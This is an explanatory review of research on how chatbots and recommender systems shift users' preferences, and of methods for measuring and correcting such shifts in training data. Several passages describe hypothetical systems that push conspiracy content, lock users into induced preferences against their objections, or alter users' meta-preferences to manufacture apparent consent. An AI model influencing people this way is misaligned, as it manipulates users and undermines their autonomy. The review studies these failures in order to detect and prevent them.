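The two objectives that protect both Bob and Derek are very cautious. The constraint on real-time reward rules out improvements as well as harm, and in most of the paper's examples it allows only inaction. ParetoUD is slightly more permissive. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook and the teacher Taylor might become would disagree about which career is better, but both agree with undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the assistant may encourage either career. But a single push is 110 points worse than inaction by Bob's original standards, so ParetoUD forbids it however enthusiastic he later becomes.

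Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in real settings. Carroll and colleagues concede this and suggest that if no action passes the test, developers might ask whether they should build the system at all. For a chatbot that already has hundreds of millions of users, the test is more useful for screening particular changes. An answer that corrects a factual error would probably satisfy users whether or not they had acquired a taste for bullet points, but one that merely adds bullet points might satisfy only those who had.

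### A baseline that starts too late

These examples assume a user whom no system has influenced, but developers of a successor model usually start with people who have used earlier versions for months or years.

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his initial preferences. Under the initial-reward objective, each push gets a reward of 100 and each step of inaction gets −100, so the best policy is to push forever. If Bob recovered his original views, the system would convert him again despite his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

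Under the natural-shifts objective, a system that makes a new plan at every step never stops pushing, even though Bob would recover one step after it stopped. Bob is a conspiracy theorist now, so conspiracist Bob judges the current step and original Bob judges only the later ones. The best plan is therefore to push once more and then stop. At the next step Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, so the system makes the same plan and pushes again. A company that measures its baseline afresh for every successor risks the same result.

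Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave this Bob alone, but only because he can recover. If he would remain a conspiracy theorist even without the system, pushing more content at him wouldn't count as influence under the formal definition, because he would end up the same under inaction. ParetoUD would also exclude original Bob's objections, because it considers only the cognitive states that the user can still reach. Carroll and colleagues note that adding unreachable states would make the test stricter. A developer could then include users' preferences from before their first exposure, if anyone had recorded them.

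The same thing happens with the bullet-point figures. Suppose users choose bullet points 60% of the time when the successor launches in July, and 63% of the time by December. If there had never been a chatbot, the share would have been 53% in both months. The influence is 3 points when measured against July's preferences. If the baseline is instead a world where the company shut the chatbot down in July, the influence depends on how long users' taste for bullet points would have lasted. If it had faded completely by December, the baseline would be 53% and the influence 10 points. If it hadn't faded at all, the baseline would be 60% and the influence 3 points. A baseline that starts in July therefore misses the most when the earlier model's influence lasts longest.

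Avoiding this requires a baseline from before people's first exposure to any version, but the PRISM-X study showed that people without exposure are getting hard to find. People who have avoided chatbots until now probably differ from typical users in other ways, so their preferences are a doubtful guide to what typical users would have wanted.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Even a perfect no-chatbot baseline would not show whether a change was bad. Suppose that in January users choose a correct answer over a confident but wrong one 50% of the time. The chatbot often shows them how to check a source, and by July they choose the correct answer 70% of the time. Without the chatbot, they would still choose it 50% of the time.

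By definition, all 20 points are an induced preference shift. July's choices imply a gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, between the scores of the correct and wrong answers. If a correction removed the whole shift, it would remove what users had learned as if it were damage. The gap would fall to zero, and training on the reward model's scores would not teach the successor to prefer the correct answer.

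Carroll and colleagues agree that it seems strange to say someone's preferences have changed when only their beliefs about the world have. But reward models learn from choices, and a choice doesn't show whether someone has acquired a new taste or noticed a mistake.

Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should not increase users' factual errors about matters that shape their preferences, and that it may help to reduce those errors where reliable evidence exists. This test would protect the lesson about checking sources and count against conspiracy content. It doesn't help judge a taste for bullet points, warmth or reassurance, which need not depend on any factual belief.

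A change can also be welcome without involving new knowledge. In Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it nudges her to exercise anyway, she becomes energetic, is glad it did, and wants it to nudge her when she is tired in future. The scores are the same as Bob's. When tired, Diana gives inaction 10 and a nudge −100, and when energetic, she gives inaction −100 and a nudge 100. Many people would approve of the nudge and condemn the conspiracy content, but no formula that uses only these scores can distinguish the two cases. The developer has to add a view from outside the model, such as one about health, truth or autonomy.

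The no-system baseline can also preserve harmful preferences. Kanwal and Tran consider it insufficient where people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, because leaving those preferences alone may not respect anyone's agency.

Disagreement about legitimacy affects which correction to use. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies moral judgments that change over time, points out that giving more weight to recent choices may be appropriate when people have formed better-considered views. When their answers merely fluctuate, training that is robust to noise is more suitable. Choosing between these methods requires knowing why people's judgments changed.

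One could also consider several versions of a person instead of letting one decide. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues against freezing people's values, because that could prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change. It cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that people choosing rationally should weigh their past, present and future values together.

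The result depends heavily on the weights. If Bob's original self has weight w and his conspiracist self has weight 1 − w, a step of inaction is worth 10w − 100(1 − w) and a push is worth −100w + 100(1 − w). The push scores higher when w is below 200/310, or about 0.65. With equal weights, the push scores 0 and inaction scores −45. This calculation assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which is hard to justify. And if the weights come from Bob's current preferences, the system can change the weights by changing those preferences.

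### Asking users which changes they want

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that no causal baseline can separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones. They find penalizing unnatural shifts promising but reject using a random recommender to define "natural", because some users like how a recommender changes them. To identify those changes, a system has to learn users' meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms but wish they liked them.

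People can also care about how their preferences change. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call such concerns preference-change preferences and distinguish permissible change from manipulation. A person might welcome a new taste that came from trying many kinds of writing, but resent the same taste if a company had cultivated it to increase sales.

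Ashton and Franklin suggest two ways to find out. A recommender that could predict how an item would change someone could ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers. It could also tell users what it had inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and treat the inference as an anomaly if they disagreed. A chatbot could similarly ask, "You've been choosing shorter answers lately. Should I keep writing them?"

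Asking users how they feel about a change has advantages over using a baseline. They could say they were glad to have learned to spot errors, or that they wished they hadn't come to depend on reassurance. Meta-preferences may also be more stable than preferences. Ashton and Franklin give the example of a fast-food restaurant, which may change what someone wants to eat right now but not their wish to be healthy.

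In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position and tries to influence users, often because they wanted to make their own decisions. This doesn't show that the other 82% would consent to such influence. It is also weak evidence about gradual changes in taste, which can happen without the model advancing any position.

The main weakness of asking users is that a system can change their answers. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could alter users' meta-preferences and then change their preferences with apparent permission, but leave open how easy this would be. Conspiracist Bob would sincerely say he was glad to have learned the truth. Kanwal and Tran's "reflective endorsement" requirement has this problem because it relies on the person's preferences at the end of the period. They combine it with the influence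 budget and the test for factual errors, which would limit some ways of manufacturing approval.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. As Carroll and colleagues recount, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgment, and proposes that people should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends this rule to policies with many steps and is similarly strict, so it protects Bob but also stops the system from getting Diana off the couch.

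Asking more general questions could reduce this problem. Diana rejects a nudge when she is tired, but last week she might have agreed that she would like to exercise more. A new user who prefers the confident wrong answer might still say that they want to get better at spotting mistakes. Companies could ask general questions at sign-up, then ask months later about the specific changes that have occurred. But general wishes can be interpreted in many ways, and a user who asks for "clear answers" in January hasn't agreed to prefer bullet points by July.

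For people who already use chatbots, even the answer they give at sign-up may reflect earlier models. The trial of bullet points and paragraphs could show how much of people's endorsement comes from exposure, if researchers also asked everyone whether they would be glad to have come to prefer bullet points. If the bullet-point group said yes more often, some of its approval would itself be an induced shift.

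## Simulating the preferences users would have had

After choosing a baseline, a company must still estimate what its users would have preferred under it, but its logs contain only what people chose from the content its own systems showed them. In their 2022 paper on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues propose using such logs to learn how preferences respond to content, then simulating how users would interact with a recommender that nobody has deployed.

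### Inferring preferences from choices

At each step t, the recommender shows a list of items, called a slate s_t, and the user picks one item x_t. The user's preferences u_t and the items are vectors (lists of numbers). An item's value to the user is the dot product u_t·x_t, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The log contains every slate and every choice, but not the user's preferences u_t.

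The method therefore uses two models. A neural network reads the slates and choices so far and outputs a belief about the user's next preferences, meaning a probability for each set of preferences the user might have. A choice model, which the researchers assume rather than learn, gives the probability that someone with preferences u picks item x from slate s. Combining the two gives a prediction about something the log does contain:

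P(x_{t+1} | s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = Σ_u P(x_{t+1} | u_{t+1} = u, s_{t+1}) · P(u_{t+1} = u | s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})

Here s_{0:t} denotes the slates from step 0 to step t. Suppose a new user is equally likely to be an enthusiast, who picks bullet points 80% of the time, or a casual user, who picks them 40% of the time. The predicted chance that the user picks bullet points is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. If they do, the probability that they are an enthusiast should rise to 0.4/0.6, or 67%, which raises the next prediction to 67% as well. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the logged choices, so training needs no record of anyone's true preferences.

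### Running the simulation forward and starting it earlier

To predict preferences under a new recommender, the method adds imaginary steps to a user's history:

1. The network reads the history so far and outputs a belief about the next preferences.
2. The new recommender picks the next slate.
3. The choice model turns the belief and the slate into choice probabilities, and the program draws one choice at random.
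4. The program adds the slate and the choice to the history and returns to step 1.

Averaging the beliefs over many such runs gives an estimate for any future step. The paper uses random recommendations as a stand-in for having no recommender, so if the new recommender shows random items, the result is an estimate of natural preference shift.

This forward simulation starts from users as they are today, including whatever earlier recommenders did to them. To estimate what they would have preferred if the new recommender had been there from the beginning, Carroll and colleagues train two more networks. One works backwards, estimating a user's initial preferences from everything after the first step. Multiplying by the probability of the first choice then brings in the missing step:

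P(u_0 | s_{0:T}, x_{0:T}) ∝ P(x_0 | s_0, u_0) · P(u_0 | s_{1:T}, x_{1:T})

The other network takes this estimate and predicts how the user's preferences would develop from there. The logs contain no counterfactual histories to train it on, so the researchers train it to reconstruct what users did under the old recommender, then run it on slates those users never saw.

The backward step recovers only a user's preferences, not any beliefs and habits that affect later preferences. "Initial" also means the start of the log, so the baseline starts too late for anyone who used earlier versions before then.

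### The test on simulated users

Since nobody can look up a real person's preferences, Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Preferences and items were directions on a circle, with content spread evenly around it, and users started out near 130° (with a standard deviation of 20°). They chose according to

P(x | s, u) ∝ (share of x in the slate) · exp(β u·x)

where β sets how consistently people follow their preferences. It varied around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Faced with an even mix of content, a user at 80° is about 7 times as likely to pick a perfectly matching item as an opposite one, while a user at 270° is about 3,000 times as likely. The average match works out to 0.45 at 80° and 0.86 at 270°, where 1 is perfect. Both points attract users, but a recommender that maximizes engagement does best by moving people to 270°.

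The rule for how preferences drift came from an economic theory by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their preferences. A simulated user gives each possible next set of preferences the value

V(u_{t+1}) = E[λ r(u_t) + (1 − λ) r(u_{t+1})]

where r(u) is how much the user expects to enjoy the next item, judged by preferences u. The user then adopts u_{t+1} with a probability that grows exponentially with V. Carroll and colleagues set λ to 0.9, which gives the user's current preferences nine times the weight of the new ones. They also made users overreact to the latest slate by cubing each item's share of it. If a slate is 60% sport and 40% news, its viewer expects the next one to be 77% sport.

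The data were 10,000 histories of ten steps each, with 7,500 used for training and 2,500 for checking. In half the histories, the recommender picked at random from slates that each concentrated on one part of the circle. In the other half, it showed the even mix 80% of the time and one of the concentrated slates the other 20%.

The benchmark was exact inference with the true drift rule, which gives the best possible estimates from the same data. The learned model predicted the next step's preferences about as well as the benchmark did. It also reproduced the average path of 1,000 users under a random recommender, which had produced none of the training data. Its estimates of initial preferences were slightly worse than the benchmark's. Its counterfactual estimates for individual users were somewhat less accurate than its other estimates, probably because errors in its estimates of initial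 preferences carried over and because the recommender had changed.

Carroll and colleagues also gave the method a choice model with the wrong values of β around the circle. Its estimates stayed close to the benchmark, though larger errors in β made them worse. The wrong choice model also predicted held-out choices less well, which a company can check without knowing anyone's preferences.

This was a favorable test for the model. Half the logs came from a recommender that closely resembled the random one whose effects the model had to predict. More importantly, neither logging rule depended on users' tastes, so exposure in the training data was effectively randomized, unlike exposure in logs from commercial recommenders, which are built to show people what they already seem to like.

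### What the logs must contain

Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, set out what it takes to measure a platform's effect on consumption from logs alone. Write do(a) for an intervention that sets exposure to a, regardless of what the platform would have shown, and z for everything that affects both exposure and consumption. Then

E[x | do(a)] = Σ_z E[x | a, z] P(z)

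provided that the log records z (a sufficient set of such causes) and that every exposure a occurs at least sometimes for every value of z. The second requirement is called overlap. Both apply equally to a simulator of preferences.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are on phones. Phone users choose bullet points 70% of the time and desktop users 50%, whatever they have seen before. The chatbot shows bullet points to 80% of the phone users and 20% of the desktop users. People who have seen bullet points then choose them 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of the time, compared with 54% for people who have seen paragraphs. Exposure has had no effect, but the 12-point difference looks like an induced preference shift. If the log records the device, comparing users on the same device removes the difference. If it doesn't, the simulator will attribute the 12 points to exposure.

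Now suppose the chatbot shows bullet points to every phone user. Recording the device no longer helps, because the log contains no phone user who has been reading paragraphs. A neural network will still produce an estimate for such a user, but only by extrapolating from other users.

Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will come from many different recommenders. Cheng and colleagues are less optimistic about overlap, because a platform's actions often follow directly from a user's long history, so few people have the same history but different exposure. They suggest relying on outside shocks. For example, a jump in the price of Bitcoin leads people to watch cryptocurrency videos, and the platform recommends more of them. If a later shock changes what people watch again, some people who now watch the same things will be getting different recommendations. They prove that shocks at two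 time steps are enough if the platform responds to them sufficiently, but that a shock at only one time step generally isn't.

The proof assumes that the recent past contains everything relevant to the next step. That is reasonable for what someone watches this week, but a taste that builds up over a year would violate the assumption unless the recorded state somehow included the build-up.

### A changed preference or a changed choice rule

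Even unlimited, perfectly randomized data would not remove the need to assume a choice model. Add β to the Bradley-Terry formula for two answers:

P(B chosen over A) = σ(β(r_B − r_A))

With β = 1 and a gap of 0.405 between the scores, users choose B 60% of the time. Suppose they later choose it 69% of the time. Either the gap may have doubled to 0.81, meaning they like B more than they did, or β may have doubled to 2, meaning they like B as much as before but choose more consistently, perhaps because they now read both answers first. Collecting more choices between A and B won't distinguish these explanations, because the choice depends only on the product of β and the gap.

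A change in β can't explain a rise from 50% to 60%, because scaling a gap of zero leaves it at zero, but a new habit can. If hurried users give a bonus b to whichever answer is quicker to scan, the formula becomes σ(r_B − r_A + b). The result is 60% if users have come to like bullet points (a gap of 0.405 and no bonus), and also if they would enjoy reading either answer equally but choose the one that is quicker to scan (a gap of zero and a bonus of 0.405).

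Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A person's behavior can be split into preferences and a decision rule in more than one way, and neither favoring the simplest split nor watching the person in more situations identifies the right one. That requires an assumption about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply.

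Carroll and colleagues consider a known choice model almost a necessity for their own method, and note that earlier work on preference shifts assumed even more, namely the whole rule by which preferences change. They also acknowledge that different beliefs about preferences can imply exactly the same choices. In their experiments, restricting beliefs to a few smooth peaks on the circle was enough to find good estimates. However, their check on held-out choices can only rule out a choice model that predicts badly, so it can't distinguish between two that predict equally well.

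People do change how they choose without changing what they like. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player and randomly varied what each person was told about its algorithm. Participants told that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those told that it mainly used listening time. Because assignment was random, differences in musical taste are very unlikely to explain the gap. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they adapted their behavior on real platforms, some by ignoring things they enjoyed for fear of being shown too much of them. If a platform changed how it explained its algorithm halfway through a log, an estimator with a fixed choice model would register the resulting change in behavior as a change in taste.

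Recommendations can also change consumption by telling people what is available. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, distinguishes making someone consider a film from informing them about its quality. A person who watches more documentaries after either kind of help may have liked them all along.

Sometimes the recommender itself has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a short-video platform in which celebrities urged users to go to sleep. The platform boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

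Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated an existing interest in celebrity videos, learned about it from the campaign and went on supplying more. Their evidence fits that account, including changes in what the feeds contained, although users could easily appear to have acquired the taste. To have a chance of telling the two explanations apart, a model needs to see the slates as well as what people watched, so that it can compare what people picked from similar slates before and after the campaign.

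### Preference dynamics in real users

The success of the simulated test also depends on the drift rule. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, criticize Carroll and colleagues for not discussing whether Bernheim's theory applies to people using recommenders. They propose starting from effects that psychologists have measured. In their model of mere exposure, the tendency to like what is familiar, each item pulls preferences a fraction γ of the way toward itself:

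u_{t+1} = u_t + γ(x_t − u_t)

If each showing of an item moves someone's preferences a fraction γ = 0.1 of the remaining distance toward it, ten showings move them 65% of the way. Curmei and colleagues also model hedonic adaptation, in which preferences return to a fixed personal baseline whatever the recommender shows. Without the recommender, people would end up with different preferences under the first model but the same preferences under the second. Curmei and colleagues ran both models only in simulation and left fitting them to real data for future work.

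Little of that work has followed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) names only two methods that learn preference dynamics from data. One is Carroll and colleagues' method, and the other is a method by Wang and colleagues that mainly concerns shifts with outside causes.

The music service Deezer has modelled one such effect using data from real listeners. In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) found that interest in a new song tends to rise over the first few plays, peak and then fall. Their follow-up model, *Ex2Vec* (2023), assigns a distance between each listener and each song, which shrinks with every play and grows back over time. Interest peaks at a middle distance, so a song can be too unfamiliar or too familiar. On about 1.5 million plays by 3,600 people, the model predicted whether someone would listen to most of a song with 64.3% balanced accuracy,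 compared with 50% for guessing and 59.9% for assuming that people would do the same as last time.

That gain is modest and concerns what people do rather than why. Listeners and Deezer's algorithms decided which songs came up again, so someone's twentieth play is in the data partly because they still liked the song after nineteen. Fitting the rise and fall doesn't show what that person would have liked if the song had never come up.

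*A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized experiment in which two groups read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series. Forty people cycled through the series, while the other 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. If preferences were fixed, the order shouldn't have affected average ratings. But the group that cycled rated the liberal political comics 0.57 points higher on a 9-point scale, and ratings of two other series also differed significantly.

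The average hid opposite reactions from two groups of readers. People who read comics every day rated all five series higher when the series were shown in blocks, and less frequent readers rated all five higher when the series alternated. The subgroups were small (33 daily readers and 45 others), and half an hour of comics is weak evidence about months of use. But if exposure affects heavy and light users in opposite directions, a simulator that applies one drift rule to everybody will get both groups wrong. The researchers showed that ratings depend on earlier exposure, but they didn't fit a rule to predict how.

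The largest model of this kind comes from Netflix. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used 35 days of viewing by about two million American users, with roughly 7,000 titles. As in Carroll and colleagues' method, a sequence model summarizes each person's history as a current preference state, and an assumed formula turns that state into choice probabilities. The value of title j to user i on day t is

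U_ijt = A_it·B_j + (bonus for j's position on the homepage) + noise

where A_it is the preference state and B_j describes the title. The bonus, which can differ by title but not by user, lets a recommendation raise the chance of a choice without any change in taste. To estimate it, the researchers take account of the information the recommender had about each user and rely on the random exploration that remains.

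They then checked the model against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users, in which Netflix randomly showed some kinds of titles more and others less for five weeks. When a title lost viewers because it appeared less often, the model had to predict what people watched instead. Its predictions correlated with the experimental results at 0.86. This is much stronger support than simulated users can give, but it supports the model's account of choices, and only indirectly its account of preferences.

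The preference state A_it moves when a film changes someone's taste, but also when it reveals a taste they already had, as with the new user who turned out to be an enthusiast. Economists have long tried to separate these two explanations for repeated choices, though Zielnicki and colleagues say that doing so was not their main interest. The distinction hardly matters for predicting what someone will watch tonight, but estimating an induced preference shift depends on it.

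Netflix could answer this question by giving a random group of users random recommendations for several months and then offering everyone the same titles in the same positions. By the model's estimate, random recommendations would reduce viewing by 16%.

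## Removing past influence from ratings already collected

Simulating users' preferences requires a record of what people saw as well as what they chose. Some companies have only ratings collected while a recommender was running, and want to remove its influence before training the next system. Whether this is possible depends on how the recommender affected the ratings. It may have determined which items people rated, changed what they liked, or changed the ratings they gave without changing how much they liked the items.

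### Deconvolution

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to recover the ratings that would exist without a recommender. They use a single table of ratings, with no dates and no record of what the system recommended. Deconvolution is a term from signal processing for separating a signal from something that has blurred it, such as an echo. The echo here comes from an assumed loop between ratings and recommendations:

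R_obs = R_true + H ⊙ (R_obs S)

R_obs is the table of observed ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item, and R_true is the same table without the recommender's influence. S holds the similarity between every pair of items, so R_obs S predicts a user's rating of one item from their ratings of similar ones. H marks the recommendations that users followed and agreed with, and ⊙ multiplies H and R_obs S entry by entry, so only the predictions for those recommendations become ratings. These ratings then feed into later predictions, so R_obs appears on both sides of the equation.

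The ratings table R_true, which Sinha and colleagues call "a convenient fiction", includes the influence of friends and advertising. The counterfactual baseline is therefore a world that lacks only the recommender.

Nobody knows H, and finding it out would take interviews with users. The method replaces it with a single number α, between 0 and 1, for the probability that a prediction enters the table as a rating. It also assumes that the recommender hardly changes each user's average rating or the overall size of each item's ratings, and that the echoes fade. Once both tables are in a standard form, the loop becomes

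R_obs = R_true (I + αM + α²M² + …), where M = R_trueᵀ R_true

M measures how similar the items are, and the identity matrix I leaves the table unchanged. Each later term adds a smaller contribution from people's original ratings.

The correction then takes five steps:

1. Subtract each user's average rating from their ratings, so that harsh and generous raters become comparable.
2. Divide each item's column by its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).
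3. Apply a truncated singular value decomposition. This splits the table into patterns, such as liking action films and disliking romances, and keeps the k strongest. Each pattern's strength is its singular value, σ_obs.
4. Replace each σ_obs with a corrected value, σ_true.
5. Multiply the parts back together to rebuild the table.

The loop doesn't change the patterns themselves, only their strengths. A pattern with true strength σ_true grows to σ_true(1 + ασ_true² + α²σ_true⁴ + …), which equals σ_true / (1 − ασ_true²). Solving for σ_true gives the correcting formula:

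σ_true = −1/(2ασ_obs) + √(1/(4α²σ_obs²) + 1/α)

For example, if α = 1 and a pattern has a true strength of 0.5, the first echo adds 0.125, the next adds 0.031, and the total approaches 0.667. Putting 0.667 into the formula gives −0.75 + √(0.5625 + 1) = 0.5, the true strength.

A smaller α weakens the correction. With α = 0.1, the same observed value of 0.667 falls only to 0.64. The correction is also proportionally larger for stronger patterns. With α = 1, an observed strength of 0.1 falls by 1%, while one of 2.22 falls by 64%, to 0.8.

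A pattern can be strong because many people really share a taste, and the formula can't separate this from a recommender's influence. It uses only σ_obs and α, so with α = 1 it would remove a quarter of the 0.667 pattern even if no recommender had existed. It would also shrink a natural preference shift just as it would an induced one. The value of α can't be determined from the ratings, and Sinha and colleagues set it to 1 for all their real data because this gave the sharpest contrast between observed and corrected ratings. That choice is reasonable for detecting a recommender's influence, but it makes the size of the correction an assumption.

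Most of the paper's tests concern detecting the recommender's influence. For each item, the paper plots the corrected ratings against the observed ones and fits a straight line. Ratings far enough from the line are probably due to the recommender, and the dataset's score is the share of such ratings.

On simulated data with 1,000 users and 100 items, the method was good at telling recommended ratings from original ones, though its accuracy depended on α and on how sparse the original ratings were. Its score rose in proportion to the recommender's true effect. However, the simulated recommender predicted ratings from similar items, much as the method assumes. Finding the affected ratings is also easier than recovering what they would have been without the recommender.

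The real datasets gave these scores:

| Dataset | Feedback, according to Sinha and colleagues | Share of ratings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes, two datasets) | None | 4% and 5% |
| MusicLab (songs), download counts hidden | None | 11% |
| MusicLab, download counts visible | Popularity only | 15% |
| Netflix | Recommender | 27% |
| MovieLens (films, three datasets) | Recommender | 28%, 30% and 38% |

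The order is encouraging, but Jester is a doubtful example of a site without a recommender. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) used jokes from Jester and describes it as an online joke recommender system. The two MusicLab datasets are a better comparison because they have the same number of songs and nearly the same number of users and ratings. Showing download counts raised the score by about four points. But the method also flagged 11% of the ratings from people who had neither download counts nor a recommender, and these look like false alarms.

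Sinha and colleagues attribute the rising MovieLens scores to recommendations accumulating over time. But the scores could also be affected by how few ratings the larger tables contain relative to their size. Users had rated about 15% of the possible user-movie pairs in the smallest table, 6% in the next and 2% in the largest.

The results for individual Netflix titles fit the theory better. People often discover a series through a recommendation but need no help finding its second season. Of 40 television shows with several seasons, 31 had a higher score for the first season than for the second.

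A recommendation may only reveal a taste people already had, so a company might not want to remove everything the method flags. Sinha and colleagues left for future work the question of what happens when a recommender learns from the corrected ratings.

### Causal adjustment for feedback loops

If the company kept records of its recommender's predictions, it can correct for how the system selected what to show. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) illustrates the problem with two film viewers, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. If both happen to get a drama first, they rate it highly, so the system recommends more dramas and eventually predicts the same tastes for both. Every rating is sincere, but the system never collected the ratings that would have distinguished them.

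Krauth and colleagues' method, causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), estimates how users would rate items if recommendations did not depend on past feedback. It uses the same adjustment formula as Cheng and colleagues, with recommendations as the exposure a and ratings as the outcome x. For z, they need only the recommender's estimate of users' preferences after the previous round, because they assume that past ratings affect the next recommendations only through that estimate. If the system could have shown a viewer either a drama or a horror film given the same estimate, chance decided between them, much as in a randomized experiment.

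The assumption fails if something outside the recommender affects both which films people watch and how they rate them. Suppose a marketing team promotes Christmas films in December, when people enjoy them more. The recommender's estimate doesn't reflect the team's decision, so adjusting for that estimate leaves the seasonal effect in the ratings.

The method also requires overlap, meaning that every possible set of recommendations must have a nonzero probability of being shown. It can then weight each rating in inverse proportion to the probability of the recommendation that led to it (propensity weighting), so that ratings of rarely recommended items count for more.

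Many recommenders violate this requirement by never showing a user the same item twice. CAFL handles such cases by using information from other rounds in which the item could have appeared. This works only if the user would have responded to the item the same way in every round.

CAFL assumes that recommendations don't change what people like. Its causal diagram has one fixed set of true preferences for all rounds, with no arrow from recommendations to those preferences. CAFL corrects a form of selection bias, which arises because the recommender influences which items people rate.

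Consider the users who chose bullet points 50% of the time in January and 60% in July, but who would have chosen them 53% of the time in July without a chatbot. A perfect adjustment of July's data would still give 60%, including the seven points of induced preference shift, because these users would now choose bullet points that often regardless of how the pairs they saw were selected. Fitting one fixed set of preferences to both months would give a figure between 50% and 60%, which would be close to 53% only by chance.

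Krauth and colleagues suggest an extension in which preferences vary with time, but they don't test it. Such a model could fit the rise from 50% to 60%. But it would treat preferences as depending on the date rather than on what people had seen, so we couldn't use it to work out how much of the rise the chatbot had caused.

All the experiments used simulated users. In two environments, one built from MovieLens ratings, CAFL predicted ratings of randomly chosen items more accurately than the same recommender without the correction. A recommender that learned from a random sample of items was usually more accurate than CAFL, because random data contain more information about the items a recommender would neglect.

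They also compared CAFL with earlier corrections on 3,000 simulated users and 1,000 items. The mean squared error was 2.00 without a correction, 1.90 with the best earlier method and 1.82 with CAFL, which is 9% lower than without a correction. Conditions were favorable, since the simulated users' tastes never changed and the researchers knew the probability of every recommendation. The 100 items that ranked highest for a user were ten times as likely to appear as the others, so even lower-ranked items appeared fairly often.

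CAFL was less consistent at reducing the overlap between what different users saw. The overlap fell in the MovieLens environment but rose in the other one. Learning from random data also increased it there, which suggests that the feedback loop hadn't caused the overlap in that environment.

### Anchoring by a displayed prediction

A recommender can also change users' ratings by showing them its predictions. Many sites display a predicted rating beside an item and later ask the user for their own. People's judgments tend to move toward a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

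Adomavicius and colleagues tested this in three laboratory experiments. In the first, 206 people watched a sitcom episode they hadn't seen before and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Before rating it, some saw a made-up prediction of the rating they would give. The average rating was 3.48 among those who saw a prediction of 4.5 stars, 2.78 among those who saw 1.5 stars, and 3.22 among those who saw none.

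Other participants saw the prediction only after watching, and it affected their ratings about as much (3.43 stars in the high group against 2.88 in the low group). A prediction shown after the episode can't have changed how much they enjoyed it. It probably influenced them as they decided on a rating, so the recorded preference changed more than the underlying one. The effect also depended on trust in the recommender. When the researchers described it as an early test version, the gap between the high and low groups shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant.

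The second experiment used a working recommender and 197 people, who saw its prediction for a show unchanged, raised by 1.5 stars, lowered by 1.5 stars or not at all. On average, people rated a show 0.40 stars above the unaltered prediction after seeing the raised number, and 0.12 below it after seeing the lowered one. There was no measurable difference between seeing the unaltered prediction and seeing none, with ratings averaging 0.13 and 0.14 stars above that prediction, respectively.

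In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes while the researchers changed the displayed predictions by amounts between −1.5 and +1.5 stars. Each star of change moved the average rating by about 0.35 stars. If real errors have the same effect, a prediction one star too high will appear only 0.65 stars too high once the user has rated the item. The company would then overestimate its recommender's accuracy and train the next one on distorted ratings.

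The effect also appears when money is at stake. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), a review by the same group, describes an experiment in which people named a price for songs and could buy them. Raising the displayed rating by one star increased what they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even though they had to listen to a sample first.

### Removing the anchor afterwards

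In principle, a company could reverse the effect. Suppose a rating is a weighted average of the user's own opinion and the displayed prediction, with weight a on the prediction. Then

own opinion = (rating given − a × displayed prediction) / (1 − a)

If a = 0.35, someone who saw a prediction of 4.5 stars and gave 4 would have an opinion of (4 − 0.35 × 4.5) / 0.65 = 3.73 stars. But if that person ignores predictions (a = 0), their opinion is 4, and if they are easily swayed (a = 0.7), it is 2.83. Dividing by 0.65 also magnifies noise, so a half-star error in the rating becomes an error of 0.77 stars in the corrected opinion.

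People do seem to differ this much. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the change in the displayed number and the person's response averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across individuals. Each person rated only a few dozen jokes with a prediction shown, so some of that spread is due to chance, but probably not all of it.

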